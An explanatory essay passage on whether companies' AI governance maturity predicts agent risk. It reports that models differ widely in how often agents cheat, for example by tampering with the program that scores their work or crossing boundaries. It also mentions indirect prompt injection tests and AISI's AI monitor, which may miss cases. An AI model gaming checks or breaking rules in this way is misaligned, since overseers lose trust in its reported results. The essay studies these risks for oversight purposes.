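The same bias would affect a survey that compared incidents across levels. A level 1 insurer might have 40 incidents with agents in a year and notice five, while a level 4 insurer has ten and notices nine. The survey would then record almost twice as many incidents at level 4, although the true number there is a quarter as high. Companies may also improve their governance because they have just had a serious incident, which would also make high levels look dangerous. However, an executive who has spent heavily on governance has a motive to underreport incidents, which would make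 high levels look safer.

Research on the agents themselves has got slightly further. Naik and colleagues describe a framework that scores agents on cost, speed, effectiveness, compliance with policy and reliability. The combined score had a correlation of 0.83 with 15 specialists' judgements of how ready the agents were for deployment, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone, so the specialists cared about much more than whether an agent got the right answer. But their judgements are opinions, like the managers' ratings in the early CMM surveys, and the framework graded the agents, not the companies that ran them.

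A direct test would be fairly cheap and would not require waiting for accidents at 2,300 companies. Researchers could give 40 companies with known maturity levels the same agent, running on the same model, and plant the same harmless faults in its work. They would count how many faults each company caught and measure how long it took to stop the agent. If high-level companies did much better, maturity levels would have some value in deciding whether to widen an agent's autonomy.

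### One company, two Google models

Differences between models are much better documented. Gray Swan's tracker, which the company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary it should respect. Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios with repeated runs and averages the results. A selection from the tracker and Faisal's report on it shows the range:

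| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Suppose the insurer's claims agent runs on Gemini 4 Neon and somebody switches it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The supplier, staff, procedures and certificate all stay the same, but on Gray Swan's scenarios the agent would cheat almost eight times as often. The opposite switch would make the agent much safer through no improvement in the insurer's governance.

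Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Even if every repeat of a scenario gave the same result, so that each model had only 25 separate tests, the 95% range for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be roughly 44% to 82%, and the range for Gemini 4 Neon would end at about 19%. The order of the best few models is uncertain, because there are only 25 scenarios and the 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

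Fortune (2026) reports on an experiment in which researchers put ten agents in each simulated society, all under the same laws, including bans on theft and deception. Only the society that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed orderly and kept its whole population. This is weak evidence about companies, but it is another example of identical rules producing different behaviour when the model changes.

No single score can rank models by risk for every purpose. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An insurer whose agent reads customers' emails might reasonably give that test more weight than the one for cheating.

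The cheating rates also don't predict how often agents would cheat at a particular company. A 62.8% rate on 25 chosen scenarios does not mean that 62.8% of claims repairs would involve cheating. Other evaluators count cheating differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI uses an AI monitor to find such cases and describes its results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some. A regulator that required a cheating rate below 5% would have to specify whose test to use.

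More importantly, Gray Swan's results contain almost no information about the controls of the companies that use these models, because the tracker compares models and didn't test any insurer's engineers, alarms or access rules. In the earlier example of two insurers with the same agent, slow detection multiplied the expected harm by 96. The example used invented numbers, but it shows how companies could differ by even more than the eightfold difference between models.

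Tests that varied the set-up suggest that it matters. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The average rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure. A company that writes good instructions can therefore reduce the risk from the same model by about three-quarters, at least on tasks like these.

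But the strictest instructions did not work for every model. Eight still got some passes by cheating, and in four cases the instructions increased cheating. So a company cannot assume that instructions that worked with its old model will work with the new one. A company with good change control would test them again before the switch, and that may be the best argument for caring about its maturity. An assessor could check for this by asking what happened the last time the company changed models.
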